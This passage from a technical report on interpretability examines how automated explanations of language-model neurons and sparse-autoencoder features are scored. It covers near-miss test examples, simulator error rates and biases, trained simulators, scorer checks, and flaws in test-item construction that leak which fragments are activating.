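As the "stop" example showed, a broad explanation can easily pass a test on random silent text, because almost none of that text fits the explanation. In 2024, EleutherAI called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision for this reason, and noted that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Several features can then share an explanation, which McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. If one feature is active on "cherries" and another on "plums", the explanation "fruit" will score well for both when the silent examples are random text. To show that "fruit" is too broad for the cherry feature, the tester needs silent examples about plums or other fruit.

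Features with no clear meaning can also score high against random text. Kim and colleagues computed fuzzing scores, as well as detection and embedding scores that used randomly drawn silent examples. They compared a rule based on preset thresholds with the judgement of three interpretability experts. Of the features that the reference labels classed as noisy, meaning active on examples with no coherent pattern, the rule identified 10% and passed 58% as well explained. The experts, working separately, identified 67% to 87%. The random examples may be only part of the reason. The rule passed features with an average score of just 0.35, when guessing gives 0.5, and the reference labels reflect the judgement of one of the researchers, who consulted a language model.

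### Text that activates a similar feature

SAE features with similar directions often respond to related text. A tester can therefore find harder silent examples by collecting fragments on which the feature under test is silent but a feature with a similar direction is active.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to SAEs for eight language models. Besides the random silent examples, each feature had up to 50 harder ones from its neighbours. One model wrote the explanations and another judged whether each example would activate the feature, and then the two models swapped roles. The table gives the average AUC for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE:

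| Language model | Qwen explains, random | Qwen explains, harder | Mistral explains, random | Mistral explains, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
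| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Every score falls when the silent examples are harder. The average over the eight models drops from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen's explanations and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral's. The largest drop, for Gemma-2-9B, removes about half of the score's margin over guessing, so the scorer ranks an activating example above a harder silent one only about two times in three.

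The harder examples also change comparisons between models. When Qwen writes the explanations, Gemma-2-9B scores 0.080 higher than GPT-2 with random silent text, but 0.002 lower with the harder examples. The explanations of Gemma-2-9B's units were better at excluding unrelated text, but no better at excluding similar text.

The choice of silent examples can also change a comparison between two ways of training an SAE. The paper proposes removing one dominant direction from the model's activity before training. This raises the score on random silent text from 0.586 to 0.699 for the 100 features with the largest effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, with Mistral as the explainer. The improvement disappears on the harder examples, where the score goes from 0.625 to 0.621. For GPT-2, the result depends on the explainer. With Qwen, the gain is 0.257 on random text and 0.222 on the harder examples,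 but with Mistral, a gain of 0.050 becomes a loss of 0.010.

Text that activates a neighbouring feature can also activate the feature being tested. If a tester assumes the feature is silent on such text, some correct predictions will count as errors. EleutherAI put its own results with neighbours in an appendix because its method did not fully account for this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by using only examples on which the feature is silent, but when two features overlap heavily, few such examples may be left, and they may be unusual. Using neighbours also can't find near-misses that activate no neighbour. The SAEs in the table had between 3,072 and 16,384 features, so a feature's closest neighbour might still be about a rather different subject.

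A low score on these examples can also come from the way the SAE divides words among its features, rather than from a mistake by the explainer. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. "Words starting with sta" is a reasonable description of the first feature, but it wrongly includes "state". The explainer could add an exception, but the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features.

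### The same word in another context

A word search finds near-misses with very little computing, as in the "stop" example, but it works only if the activating examples share a word or phrase. For other units, the tester can search by similarity. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses this approach to find silent sentences close to the boundary, and reports that they are more effective at refuting overly broad explanations and reveal biases in existing methods. The results depend on the kind of similarity the search measures. If it compares meanings, a search based on "don't stop" may return sentences about carrying on, which don't contain "stop" and so can't show that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad.

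A tester can also build the contexts. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts each of 255,994 tokens from a model's vocabulary into a short template and records a feature's activity. One feature was silent on every token alone, but 39 tokens, including "flawless" and "soundness", activated it when "Despite" came first. "Flawless" and "Despite flawless" therefore differ by one word, and the feature is active only on the second. An explanation that mentions only positive qualities would wrongly fit "flawless" alone.

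This search covers almost the whole vocabulary, but the system has to try the right context first. Two-word inputs are also very different from ordinary text, and a feature might behave differently in a full paragraph. EleutherAI suggested a variant that starts from real activating fragments and replaces the activating word with a synonym. The tester has to rerun the language model on each edited fragment, because the synonym may activate the feature too.

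### Text that a model writes to fit the explanation

All of these methods look for text that resembles the activating examples but on which the unit is silent. A tester can instead measure precision directly by having a language model write text that fits the explanation and counting how often the unit is active.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use written text for one of their measures, which they call clarity. They compare the unit's activations on text written to fit the description with its activations on randomly drawn natural text. If $A$ is the chance that a written example has a higher activation than a natural one, then

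$$
\text{clarity}=|2A-1|.
$$

Clarity is 0 if the two kinds of text activate the unit equally and 1 if their activations are completely separate. Puri and colleagues chose natural text for the comparison because a model asked to avoid a concept may write unnatural text. They compare this to telling someone not to think about pink elephants.

*FADE* has two further measures that use only natural text. GPT-4o mini rates whether the concept is present in samples from high and low activation levels, and the researchers discard samples in which it is only partly present. Responsiveness applies the formula for clarity to the rated samples. Purity is the average precision of the unit as a detector of the concept. It falls when the unit also activates strongly on text that the description leaves out, so it is closer to what this report calls coverage.

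Written text can change a description's score. For example, one feature is active on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural text that activated the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because text written about belts did not activate the feature strongly. Other uses of "belt" are too rare in a natural sample to affect the scores much, but a model asked to write about belts produces them straight away.

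The three measures also differ when an SAE has more features. Puri and colleagues tested published descriptions for SAEs of two sizes:

| Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity fell by 0.14, while the two measures based on natural text fell by 0.03 and 0.04. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. If so, tests on natural text would miss much of the problem.

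They also examined neurons of Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions already had simulation scores. The 10% with the highest scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Selecting neurons by simulation score therefore did little to find descriptions that also did well on these three measures.

Examples written by a model can also miss relevant cases. In EleutherAI's example, a model receives the explanation "the word stop" and happens to write only sentences with "don't stop". The feature is active on all of them, so the broad explanation passes without being tested on "won't stop". When the feature stays silent, the cause can be unclear. In EleutherAI's trial with 300 explanations, a significant fraction did not lead to text that activated the feature. The explanations may have left out essential context, or the model may have written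 poor examples.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring neurons

The best-known test with written text is the audit described earlier, from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. It used a random sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations, by the paper's count, had scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, Huang and colleagues tested each explanation on 20 words or phrases, each in a sentence generated by GPT-3.5. To measure coverage, they used GPT-3.5 to sort the words that activated the neuron by whether they fitted the explanation. They then checked the test material by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

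The average precision was 0.64 and the average coverage was 0.50, so the neurons were silent on about a third of the text that should have activated them, and the explanations did not cover about half of the text that did. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, so the original explanations did contain information about their neurons.

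Some explanations were too broad and too narrow at once. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it seemed to respond to words that came after "on". It was silent on some names of days that didn't follow "on", and active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 explanations that had missed some activating text. In at least six cases, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the concept. One of these neurons had an explanation about small or minor changes. They wrote pairs of sentences for it that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and its activations were similar on both. In most of the other errors, the missed text was unrelated to the explanation but formed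 a coherent group, which suggests that these neurons each had several meanings.

### How the high scores and the audit can both be right

The audit gave different results from OpenAI's top-and-random test partly because the audit started from text that fits the explanation. It therefore penalised broad explanations that five random fragments would almost never expose.

The two tests also treat weak activations differently, so a high score and poor coverage can occur even on the same text. The correlation depends mainly on strong activations, but the audit counts every activation above zero equally. In the earlier example with recorded activations of 0, 2, 0 and 8, a simulator that predicts only the 8 gets a correlation of 0.97 but identifies just one of the two active tokens. Its coverage is 0.50, the same as the audit's average.

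Among the 300 neurons, the original score did not predict the audit's result (the correlation was −0.1). All of these neurons had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect, so the score could still be informative across all neurons.

GPT-3.5's word list may also have affected the audit's results, because it gives every word the same weight, however common the word is. Suppose a neuron with the explanation "colours" is active on 10 of the 20 colours listed, and those ten account for 90% of the mentions of colours in ordinary text. Its precision is 0.50 in the audit and 0.90 in ordinary text. If the neuron were active only on the ten rarer colours, its precision would still be 0.50 in the audit but 0.10 in ordinary text.

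The new sentences were also short and self-contained, such as "Financial planning is paramount for a secure future". A neuron that activates only in longer passages on a certain subject would stay silent on them even if its explanation were right. To measure coverage, the published example of the prompt gives GPT-3.5 a list of single words without their sentences, so an explanation that depends on context may seem not to fit a word that it fits in the original passage. Counting very small activations as active probably lowers coverage too, if the explanation describes only the stronger ones.

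A precision of 0.64 is still not a good result for explanations chosen for their high scores, but it is an average over GPT-3.5's lists, not an estimate of the neurons' precision on ordinary text.

### Text written to fall just outside the explanation

A language model can also write text that almost fits the explanation. In 2024 EleutherAI thought this would be difficult because models were not good at consistently writing such text, but newer systems depend on it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help construct counterexamples for features that seem to respond to reasoning, since these features may respond only to cues that tend to accompany it.

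Liu and colleagues built this kind of text into their score. For each explanation, a model writes prompts that fit it and "boundary" prompts on closely related subjects that do not. The researchers then record how often the feature is active on the fitting prompts and how often it is silent on the boundary prompts:

| Explanations | Features | Active on fitting prompts | Silent on boundary prompts |
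|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, an earlier system | 100 | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, final | 100 | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, first attempt | 250 | 86.6% | 80.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, final | 250 | 94.1% | 92.6% |

SAGE's explanations did much worse on the boundary prompts than on the fitting ones, so a score based only on the fitting prompts would have been considerably higher.

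The names of these measures can mislead. Liu and colleagues call the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature "activation coverage", but it is precision as defined here. Boundary prompts mainly reveal explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation is "the word stop", the model might write boundary prompts with "halt" or "cease". The feature is silent on these, so the explanation gets a full score on them even though it is too broad. Fitting prompts can show that it is too broad, because they may include "the bus will stop here", on which the feature is also silent. If the explanation is "stop after don't", a boundary prompt with "won't stop" activates the feature and shows that the explanation is too narrow.

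The final figures are probably somewhat too high, because the system revises an explanation for up to ten rounds, uses these same scores to decide what to change, and keeps the best version. It may also write new prompts between rounds. This procedure also favors the final explanations in the comparison with SAGE. The reported averages are consistent with only five prompts of each kind per feature. If so, one prompt changes a feature's score by 20 percentage points. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes both the explanations and the prompts, so if it misses a case such as "won't stop", that case will be absent from both the explanation and the test.

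### What a near-miss score leaves out

Choosing harder silent examples makes the test set less like ordinary text. Suppose an explanation fits 90% of activating fragments and 40% of near-misses. If near-misses are nine times as common as activating fragments in the corpus, the explanation wrongly fits four near-misses for every activating fragment it correctly fits, so its precision is at most 0.20. If near-misses are only a tenth as common as activating fragments, its precision can be as high as 0.96. The near-miss score is the same in both cases, so it is of little use for judging precision on ordinary text unless the tester also estimates how common near-misses are.

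For this reason, testers should report a near-miss score as well as a score on ordinary silent text, because pooling the two hides the difference between them. If an explanation wrongly fits none of 50 random fragments and 20 of 50 near-misses, its specificity is 100% on the random fragments and 60% on the near-misses. The pooled specificity is 80%, and it would change if the tester added more random fragments.

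The way a tester selects silent examples can also fix the score in advance. If a tester searches for silent fragments that fit the explanation and uses only those, specificity is zero for any explanation that fits some silent text, whether it fits ten such fragments in the corpus or ten million. Writing separate prompts for each explanation can also skew the result, because two explanations of the same unit are then tested on different prompts, and the vaguer one may get easier ones. To compare explanations, a tester can choose near-misses before reading the explanations, either from the unit's neighbours or from text similar to its activating examples, and use the same fragments for every explanation.

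## How the simulator limits and biases the score

The scorer in the worked examples with "stop" never misjudged whether a fragment fits an explanation. Real scorers make mistakes, so a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the simulator failed to apply a correct one. The test examples determine how much each mistake lowers the score.

### What a small error rate costs

A simulator's mistakes lower the score of a perfect explanation as much as the same mistakes caused by a flawed explanation would. Suppose the simulator recognises 90% of the fragments on which a feature is active and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the same error rates as in the earlier example of a mixed test. With equal numbers of active and inactive fragments, the correlation is again 0.89. On ordinary text, if the feature is active on one fragment in 10,000, the correlation is 0.09.

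The feature is active on 100 of a million fragments of ordinary text, and the simulator flags 90 of those 100. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 inactive fragments, so its precision is only 0.009, and the square root of precision times coverage is 0.09. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive fragments, the same simulator would flag 90 active fragments and one inactive one.

The cost of each type of error depends on the sample:

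| Active fragments recognised | Silent fragments wrongly flagged | Correlation, equal numbers | Correlation, active on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 90% | none | 0.90 | 0.95 |

When the test has equal numbers of active and silent fragments, missed activity accounts for nearly all of the loss in score, but on ordinary text false alarms do. To score 0.8 on ordinary text, a simulator that recognises 90% of the active fragments would have to wrongly flag no more than about one silent fragment in 27,000.

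False alarms can also give a good explanation and a bad one nearly the same score. With a perfect scorer, the explanation "stop after don't or won't" has a correlation of 1.00 on all text, and "the word stop" has 0.32. With the simulator above, they score 0.089 and 0.086, because the about 10,000 false alarms on unrelated text far outnumber the 900 fragments that "the word stop" wrongly fits.

Near-misses preserve the difference between the two explanations' scores. In a test with equal numbers of activating examples and near-misses, the simulator would accept 90% of both under "the word stop", so that explanation would score a correlation of 0. The complete explanation would still score 0.89, or 0.70 if near-misses were harder to judge and the simulator wrongly accepted a fifth of them.

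A simulation test has many silent tokens even when half of its fragments are active. If a feature is active on one token in each of five 64-token fragments and silent on five other fragments, only 5 of the 640 tokens are active. A simulator that recognises 90% of active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of silent ones would get a correlation score of about 0.61. Detection with the same error rates per fragment would score 0.89.

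### Reading out the predictions

Getting predictions from a simulator token by token costs far more than getting them all at once. Paulo and colleagues estimate that for 100 fragments, the token-by-token method needs 46,700 output tokens and the all-at-once method needs 5. At the prices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, simulating 100,000 features token by token would cost about $219,000, compared with $5,500 for detection.

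The predictions can also differ. If a model gives a probability of 70% to 0 and 30% to 10, the all-at-once method predicts the average, 3. A model that writes only its most likely number predicts 0, as it would if it gave a probability of 100% to the unit being silent.

The all-at-once method needs token probabilities, so researchers have often chosen a model based on whether it provides them. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations but simulated with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, because GPT-4's public interface did not return token probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues had already made the same substitution. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers without a local model can simulate only with the token-by-token method, which costs roughly 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

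Seeing only the simulator's most probable tokens can also cause errors. Chen ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B as an all-at-once simulator and at first collected only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. In 21 of 100 trial fragments, at least one position had no number among those 20, so the whole fragment failed. Chen then collected the top 100 and dropped the 88 of 11,590 fragments that still failed. Filling the gaps with zeros would have counted a technical failure as a prediction that the unit was silent.

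The method of extracting predictions from the simulator can matter as much as the choice of model. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 0.125 with the all-at-once method. When Chen asked the same model a separate question about each token, with ten answer levels, the average was 0.068. The prompts were also worded differently, so the extraction method may not explain the whole gap.

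### How much the simulator's ability matters

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were better simulators, but that even the best model was worse than people. The models in that comparison are now several generations old.

Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations of SAE features. The medians were:

| Scorer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
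|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Claude was better than Llama 70B only at simulation, the harder task, and the smallest model was worse than both at every task. The simulation figures come from just 100 features, but the differences are large enough that a reader comparing scores from two papers could easily mistake a better simulator for better explanations. In a separate comparison of explainers, the median simulation score was 0.30 for explanations by Claude and 0.29 for those by Llama 70B.

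Claude's simulation scores also agreed more closely with the other tests. When Claude replaced Llama 70B as the simulator on these 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from Llama's mistakes.

EleutherAI found in 2024 that the size of the scorer affects detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanation. Scores from models of different sizes were correlated, so EleutherAI suggested that a calibration curve could convert one model's scores to another's. Such a curve can correct the overall level of the scores, but it can't recover distinctions that the weaker scorer missed. In the same study, the fuzzing scorer rejected almost none of the wrongly marked examples, even though the wrong marks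 were on randomly chosen tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer.

A wider range of simulators appears in Chen's test of the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Each received GPT-4's explanations and the same text:

| Simulator | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, stored predictions from 2023 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all at once | 0.125 |
| Qwen3 8B, one question per token | 0.072 |
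| Llama 3.1 8B, one question per token | 0.068 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 0.012 |
| Laya, 421 million parameters | 0.000 |

Laya is a family of small open models that, like Jev, choose among fixed answers. Someone who used only Laya might have concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worthless. The ranking is uncertain even at the top of the table. Jev's lead over GPT-4 comes mostly from telling fragments apart, and it disappears when the score is a rank correlation (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4).

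On the same 49 SAE features, Jev averaged 0.331 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194. Chen had cut the test fragments from web pages at random positions, so that a simulator couldn't predict the strongest activation from its position in the fragment alone. A small open model can therefore do useful simulation, but the explanations may be better than its score of 0.194 suggests.

A scorer can fail by replying in the wrong format, even if it understands the explanation. When Chen used Gemma 3 27B as a fuzzing scorer, a quarter of its replies did not follow the required format, and only 386 of 500 features had usable scores in both versions of the test. Llama 3.1 70B failed this way on 16 of 8,102 calls. If format failures are more likely on difficult items, leaving out the failed replies makes the average score too high.

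No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 as simulators. Chen planned to run a current closed language model but did not, and Paulo and colleagues' results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is at least two generations behind. Older models are also still used as judges. *ScopeSAE* (2026), an October paper on finding features across a model's layers, gives GPT-4o the contexts that activate a feature most strongly and has it return a description and a score in the same reply. The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against human annotators' ratings.

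Current models would very probably make fewer mistakes than any model in these tables, and they may well simulate better than people do. But simulating a rare feature well requires an extremely low rate of false alarms, and if an explanation is vague, it can't be clear what it was meant to include, however capable the simulator is.

### Simulators trained for the task

Researchers can also train a small model to be the simulator. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this at the research organisation Transluce. They wanted to describe every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and choose the best of many candidate descriptions for each. Most closed models could not serve as the simulator because they did not supply log-probabilities, and a large open model with the long all-at-once prompt was too slow.

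They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that takes a description and a fragment and directly predicts a level from 0 to 10 at each token. The ideal training data would pair real activations with accurate descriptions, but such descriptions take a lot of work to write by hand, so they trained the simulator in two stages. They trained the first version on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, many of them poor. They then used it to rank the candidates for a new set of 2,000 neurons and trained the second version on the highest-scoring ones.

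To compare automated descriptions with human ones, the team scored both for 100 neurons with the trained simulator and with a much larger model that had only been given instructions:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions score higher than the human ones with both simulators, but the scores themselves depend on the simulator's training. Replacing the simulator changes the score by more than 0.2, while replacing the human writer with the automated system changes it by about 0.05. The comparison also somewhat favours the automated system, because it chose the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron and the person tried an average of three.

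The trained simulator may predict activations better without being better at applying descriptions, because its training rewards it for matching the recorded activations whether or not they follow from the description. For example, many training descriptions might be "the word stop" for neurons that are active only on "don't stop". The simulator could then learn to predict activity only when "stop" follows "don't", and would give the description a high score even though it is too broad. Choi and colleagues warn of a related risk, that the simulator may learn patterns that people can't interpret and so favour descriptions that are less useful to people.

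In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a later simulator for SAE features. They trained it on labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects SAE features and their explanations. The simulator predicts activations token by token for features of Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce has released it, but running it requires Transluce's own software.

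Li and colleagues used it to test models that they had trained to describe features. They also had a language model rate how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. Its ratings agreed with human ones 81% of the time. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Source of the description | Similarity to the Neuronpedia label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
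| Trained Llama 3.1 8B (efficient training) | 0.760 | 0.456 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.771 | 0.427 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| SelfIE, which prompts an untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.401 | 0.364 |
| The Neuronpedia label itself | 1.000 | 0.433 |

The first model was trained on Neuronpedia labels, but its descriptions scored higher than those labels on features outside its training set. The descriptions may be more accurate, since a model trained on thousands of imperfect labels can average out their errors. Their wording may also be closer to the kind the simulator learned to use. The simulation score alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. The third and fourth rows also rank differently on the two measures. Copying the label of a similar feature gives a much closer match to the correct label, but SelfIE's descriptions have the higher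 simulation score.

### Where the simulator's judgement may be biased

Random mistakes lower most scores, but a bias can raise the score of a particular kind of explanation. This makes bias a bigger problem when a tester compares explainers. The evidence is much stronger for some suspected biases than for others.

A simulator could score above zero by guessing from the text alone, whatever the explanation. If a unit is mostly active on names and technical terms, for example, the simulator could predict activity on unusual words and none on "the" or "of". Models that were only given instructions seem to gain little this way. With explanations taken from other features, Paulo and colleagues found a median simulation score of −0.02, and Chen found averages between 0.01 and 0.03 for Jev and the open 8-billion-parameter models.

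A trained scorer can get most of its score without explanations. Chen trained a small model on stored fragments from Neuronpedia to predict where features are active, and it averaged 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations averaged 0.438, or 83% as much. The strongest activation is usually in the middle of these fragments, which gives the model a clue, as the next section discusses. On fragments cut at random positions, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

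Simulation scoring plausibly favours explanations that name easily recognised words, but so far only individual cases support this. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with a long explanation about logical operators, conjunctions and "simple addition". The simulator correctly predicted activity on "plus" and on nothing else in the sentence, and the explanation scored 0.73. Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.04. In one sentence, the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and a later "to", but missed the real activity in "to close down". The second explanation may have scored lower because it fits words in almost every sentence, while the first leads to a distinctive word, but it may also be a worse explanation. To isolate the bias, a researcher would need pairs of explanations that fit exactly the same text, one with a list of words and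 the other with a general description.

Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning, and found the scores fairly stable. They caution that this result may understate how much wording matters, because Gemini Flash also scored the paraphrases.

A simulator may also supply details that the explanation leaves out. Given "names of fruit", it will probably predict no activity on "Apple" in a sentence about computers, although the explanation doesn't mention companies. If the neuron is inactive there, the explanation gets credit for an exception that the simulator worked out. Some of this credit is fair, because a person would often read the phrase the same way. The credit becomes a problem when the simulator relies on knowledge of how neurons usually behave, as a trained simulator could. The studies above didn't measure how often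 this happens.

The simulator may interpret a vague phrase the same way the explainer does, especially if both are the same model. For example, an explainer might write "formal connecting language" for a set of words that a second copy of the model would also choose but most people would not. Bills and colleagues considered an extreme version, in which explanations predict activity well in a way that people can't interpret. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which is evidence against this as a general account of the results. Shared interpretations could still raise scores by a smaller amount.

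Lee and colleagues' results hint that a simulator may give higher scores to explanations written by the same model. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator and the original prompt with both explainers. For neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 0.242 and GPT-4's 0.228, but human raters preferred GPT-4's explanations, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average against 3.5. This would be expected if GPT-3.5 simulated neurons better from its own explanations. However, the two explainers had samples of different sizes, so the neurons were not all the same, and the raters were five of the researchers. A proper test would cross two explainers with two simulators on the same neurons and check whether each simulator gives higher scores to its own model's explanations.

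### Checking the scorer

The least expensive check is to give the simulator the explanation of a different unit and leave the test fragments unchanged. If the score hardly drops, the simulator isn't using the explanation, or the explanations are so similar that swapping them makes no difference. In Chen's tests, this shuffling had a large effect on the stronger simulators:

| Simulator and test | Correct explanation | Shuffled explanation |
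|---|---|---|
| Jev, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, 49 SAE features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B all at once, 49 SAE features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B one question per token, 400 neurons | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 8B one question per token, 400 neurons | 0.072 | 0.030 |

For the two Laya models, Chen could not distinguish the scores with correct explanations from those with shuffled ones. Their near-zero scores are therefore evidence about the simulators, not the explanations. The shuffled control is more useful when averaged over many neurons than for a single neuron, because even Jev scored higher with the shuffled explanation on 66 of the 400 neurons.

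A shuffled explanation is a weak baseline because it usually concerns an unrelated subject. Scoring higher than this baseline shows that the simulator's predictions depend on the explanation, but for a unit that responds to cherries, a broad explanation such as "fruit" will outscore "court cases" as easily as "cherries" will. A harder comparison would use the explanation of a similar unit.

A shuffled explanation also directs the simulator to the wrong words, so its score can understate how well the simulator would guess with no explanation. A blank explanation tests this more directly, but it is an unusual input. Chen's trained scorer kept only 12% of its score with a blank explanation and 31% with a shuffled one, yet the version trained without explanations reached 83%. Testers who use a trained simulator should therefore train a second copy without explanations and use it as the baseline.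 For a prompted model, a neutral description may work better than a blank one. Paulo and colleagues use "Various unrelated sentences" as the default explanation in surprisal scoring, which compares how well a model predicts each fragment with the real explanation and with the default.

A second scorer, preferably from a different developer, shows whether a conclusion depends on the first. The tester should compare how the two scorers rank the explanations, as well as the scores they give. Lee and colleagues tested five prompts for writing explanations with GPT-3.5. Their human raters and GPT-3.5 simulator agreed on the best two prompts and the worst one, but not on the order of the other two. Small differences in score may have a technical cause. When Chen reran fuzzing items with the same Llama 3.1 70B model that Neuronpedia had used, the balanced accuracy was 0.861 instead of the stored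 0.812.

The second scorer can also recheck the fragments that the first one flagged. In the invented case at the start of this section, the simulator flagged 90 active fragments and about 10,000 silent ones. If a second scorer had the same error rates but independent errors, 81 active fragments and about 100 silent ones would pass both, and the correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.60. Real models tend to make errors on the same items, so the gain would be smaller. Because the second scorer reads only the flagged fragments, about 1% of the total, it can be a much more expensive model.

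Human labels are the most direct way to separate the explanation's errors from the scorer's. A person reads the explanation and a sample of fragments, without knowing where the unit is active, and marks which fragments fit. If the scorer rejected an active fragment that the person accepts, the scorer probably made a mistake. If the person also rejects it, the explanation is probably too narrow. Paulo and colleagues collected simpler human judgements, asking people to rate how well 81 explanations described a total of about 700 contexts. The rank correlation between test scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so even the best of these tests is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

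A tester who has enough human labels can also correct for the scorer's mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of fitting fragments that the scorer accepts and $f$ the share of non-fitting fragments that it wrongly accepts. If it accepts a share $A$ of some group of fragments, the share that really fits is approximately

$$
\frac{A-f}{s-f}.
$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.01, and the scorer accepts 72% of the activating examples. The corrected coverage is $0.71/0.89$, or about 0.80. A small error in $f$ hardly changes this estimate.

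The same correction is of little use for estimating an explanation's precision when the feature is rare. If the scorer accepts 1.1% of the silent fragments, the explanation fits about 0.11% of them if $f$ is 1%, about 0.22% if $f$ is 0.9%, and none if $f$ is 1.1%. For a feature that is active on one fragment in 10,000 and an explanation with full coverage, the precision could be anything from 4% to 100%. People would have to label many thousands of fragments to measure $f$ accurately enough. Checking the flagged fragments by hand or testing on near-misses is a better use of their time.

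## Clues in the test items that give away the answer

The way a tester prepares the test items can raise an explanation's score by revealing which fragments are activating, even without the explanation, whereas a scorer's mistakes usually lower the score. After choosing the fragments, a program decides where to cut each one and, for fuzzing, which tokens to mark. If it does this differently for activating and silent fragments, a simple rule can tell them apart.

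Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it uses only the way an item was made (the positions of the tokens, the marks, and which fragment a token belongs to) and not the explanation or the words of the fragment. Chen found usable clues in three of the four public pipelines tested: the order of the fragments in OpenAI's top-and-random files, described earlier; the number and position of the marks in fuzzing; and the position of the strongest activation in fragments cut for simulation.

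### More marks on the silent examples

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. Each run has twenty activating examples and five silent ones, nearly all 17 tokens long. The code marks them in three steps:

1. In each activating example, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that example.
2. It counts the tokens with any activation at all, averages this count over the activating examples, and rounds up. Call the result $n$.
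3. In each silent example, it marks $n$ tokens, using the same random seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places.

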